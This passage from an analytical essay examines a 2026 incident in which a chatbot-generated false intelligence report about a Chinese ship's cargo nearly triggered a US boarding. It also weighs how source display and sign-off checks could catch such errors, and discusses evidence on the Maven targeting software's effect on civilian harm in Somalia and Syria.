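At Minab, old information looked current. The CNN exclusive *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report that looked like finished intelligence and circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the same war. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

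The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific who had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The fullest summary of CNN's account is by Brittiney V (2026), in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, a campaigning newsletter:

1. The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret signals intelligence and concluded that the cargo was nuclear.
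2. The analyst used AI again to set out this conclusion as a standard intelligence report.
3. The report went up the chain of command, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air.
4. Someone looked into the report and found that the cargo identification was false, and officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to begin.

CNN relied on anonymous sources, including four for its main account, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war." The Pentagon did not comment, and the ship's real cargo and the chatbot's name are not public. It is therefore hard to tell whether the model invented the nuclear link or misread something real, such as an item with both civilian and military uses.

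Displaying sources could have helped at the first step. If the chatbot had shown the relevant line of the manifest and the intercepted message beside the word "nuclear", the analyst could have seen whether either supported it. But the analyst would have had to read them, and Defense One (2026) cites Wharton business school research which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on a model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. Genuine documents could even make a false conclusion look better supported, since few readers would expect a real manifest and a real intercept to be irrelevant to the claim.

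The second step probably did more damage. Officers expect a finished report to have been checked, and the standard format gave them no reason to doubt that this one had been. If four people read a report in turn and each has an even chance of opening the sources, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of them will. If each reader assumes from the format that someone else has already checked, and their chance of opening the sources falls to 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of them will falls to 19 per cent.

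The most useful display would therefore have stayed with the report as it moved up the chain. It could have marked the nuclear claim as a chatbot's inference and shown whether anyone had compared it with the originals. Readers without clearance to see an intercept could still see whether a named analyst had confirmed what it contained. The software could also prevent anyone from producing a report in the standard format until somebody had confirmed each claim. A hurried analyst could still tick every box without looking, but would have put their name to checks they had not done.

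The organisation caught the false report about the Chinese ship. A claim about nuclear components on board is startling enough to make people ask questions, and a boarding takes time to arrange. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets, and its entry looked ordinary. An army that relied on its staff to notice strange reports would be better at catching errors like the ship report than errors like the school's entry. The ship incident does not show how often false reports get through, because one about a less important cargo might never have been checked.

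### Maven's early use in Somalia

A single strike cannot show whether software like Maven makes mistakes more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examines this question in Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Shabibi concludes that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

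The timing does not show that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and American forces then carried out many more. More strikes can kill more civilians in total even if each strike kills fewer on average. If 20 strikes kill 10 civilians in one period and 60 strikes kill 24 in the next, the total more than doubles, but deaths per strike fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

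A rise in deaths per strike would be more informative, but the looser rules could still have caused it. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so researchers outside the government cannot compare those strikes with others from the same months. Even that comparison could mislead if officers used Maven mainly for the hardest cases. A single strike that killed many people could also change the result if there were few strikes to compare.

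The study is more useful as an answer to the claim that AI has already made American targeting safer for civilians. If Maven had greatly reduced the harm from each strike, some sign of it might have appeared in Somalia. The change in rules could easily have hidden a modest benefit or a modest harm. The Pentagon could settle much of this by releasing a list of the strikes that used the software.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which the detector seems to have worked. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed, and a third, named Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account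 is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle. A display showing 99 per cent confidence would have been accurate, but it would not have shown the commander who was inside.
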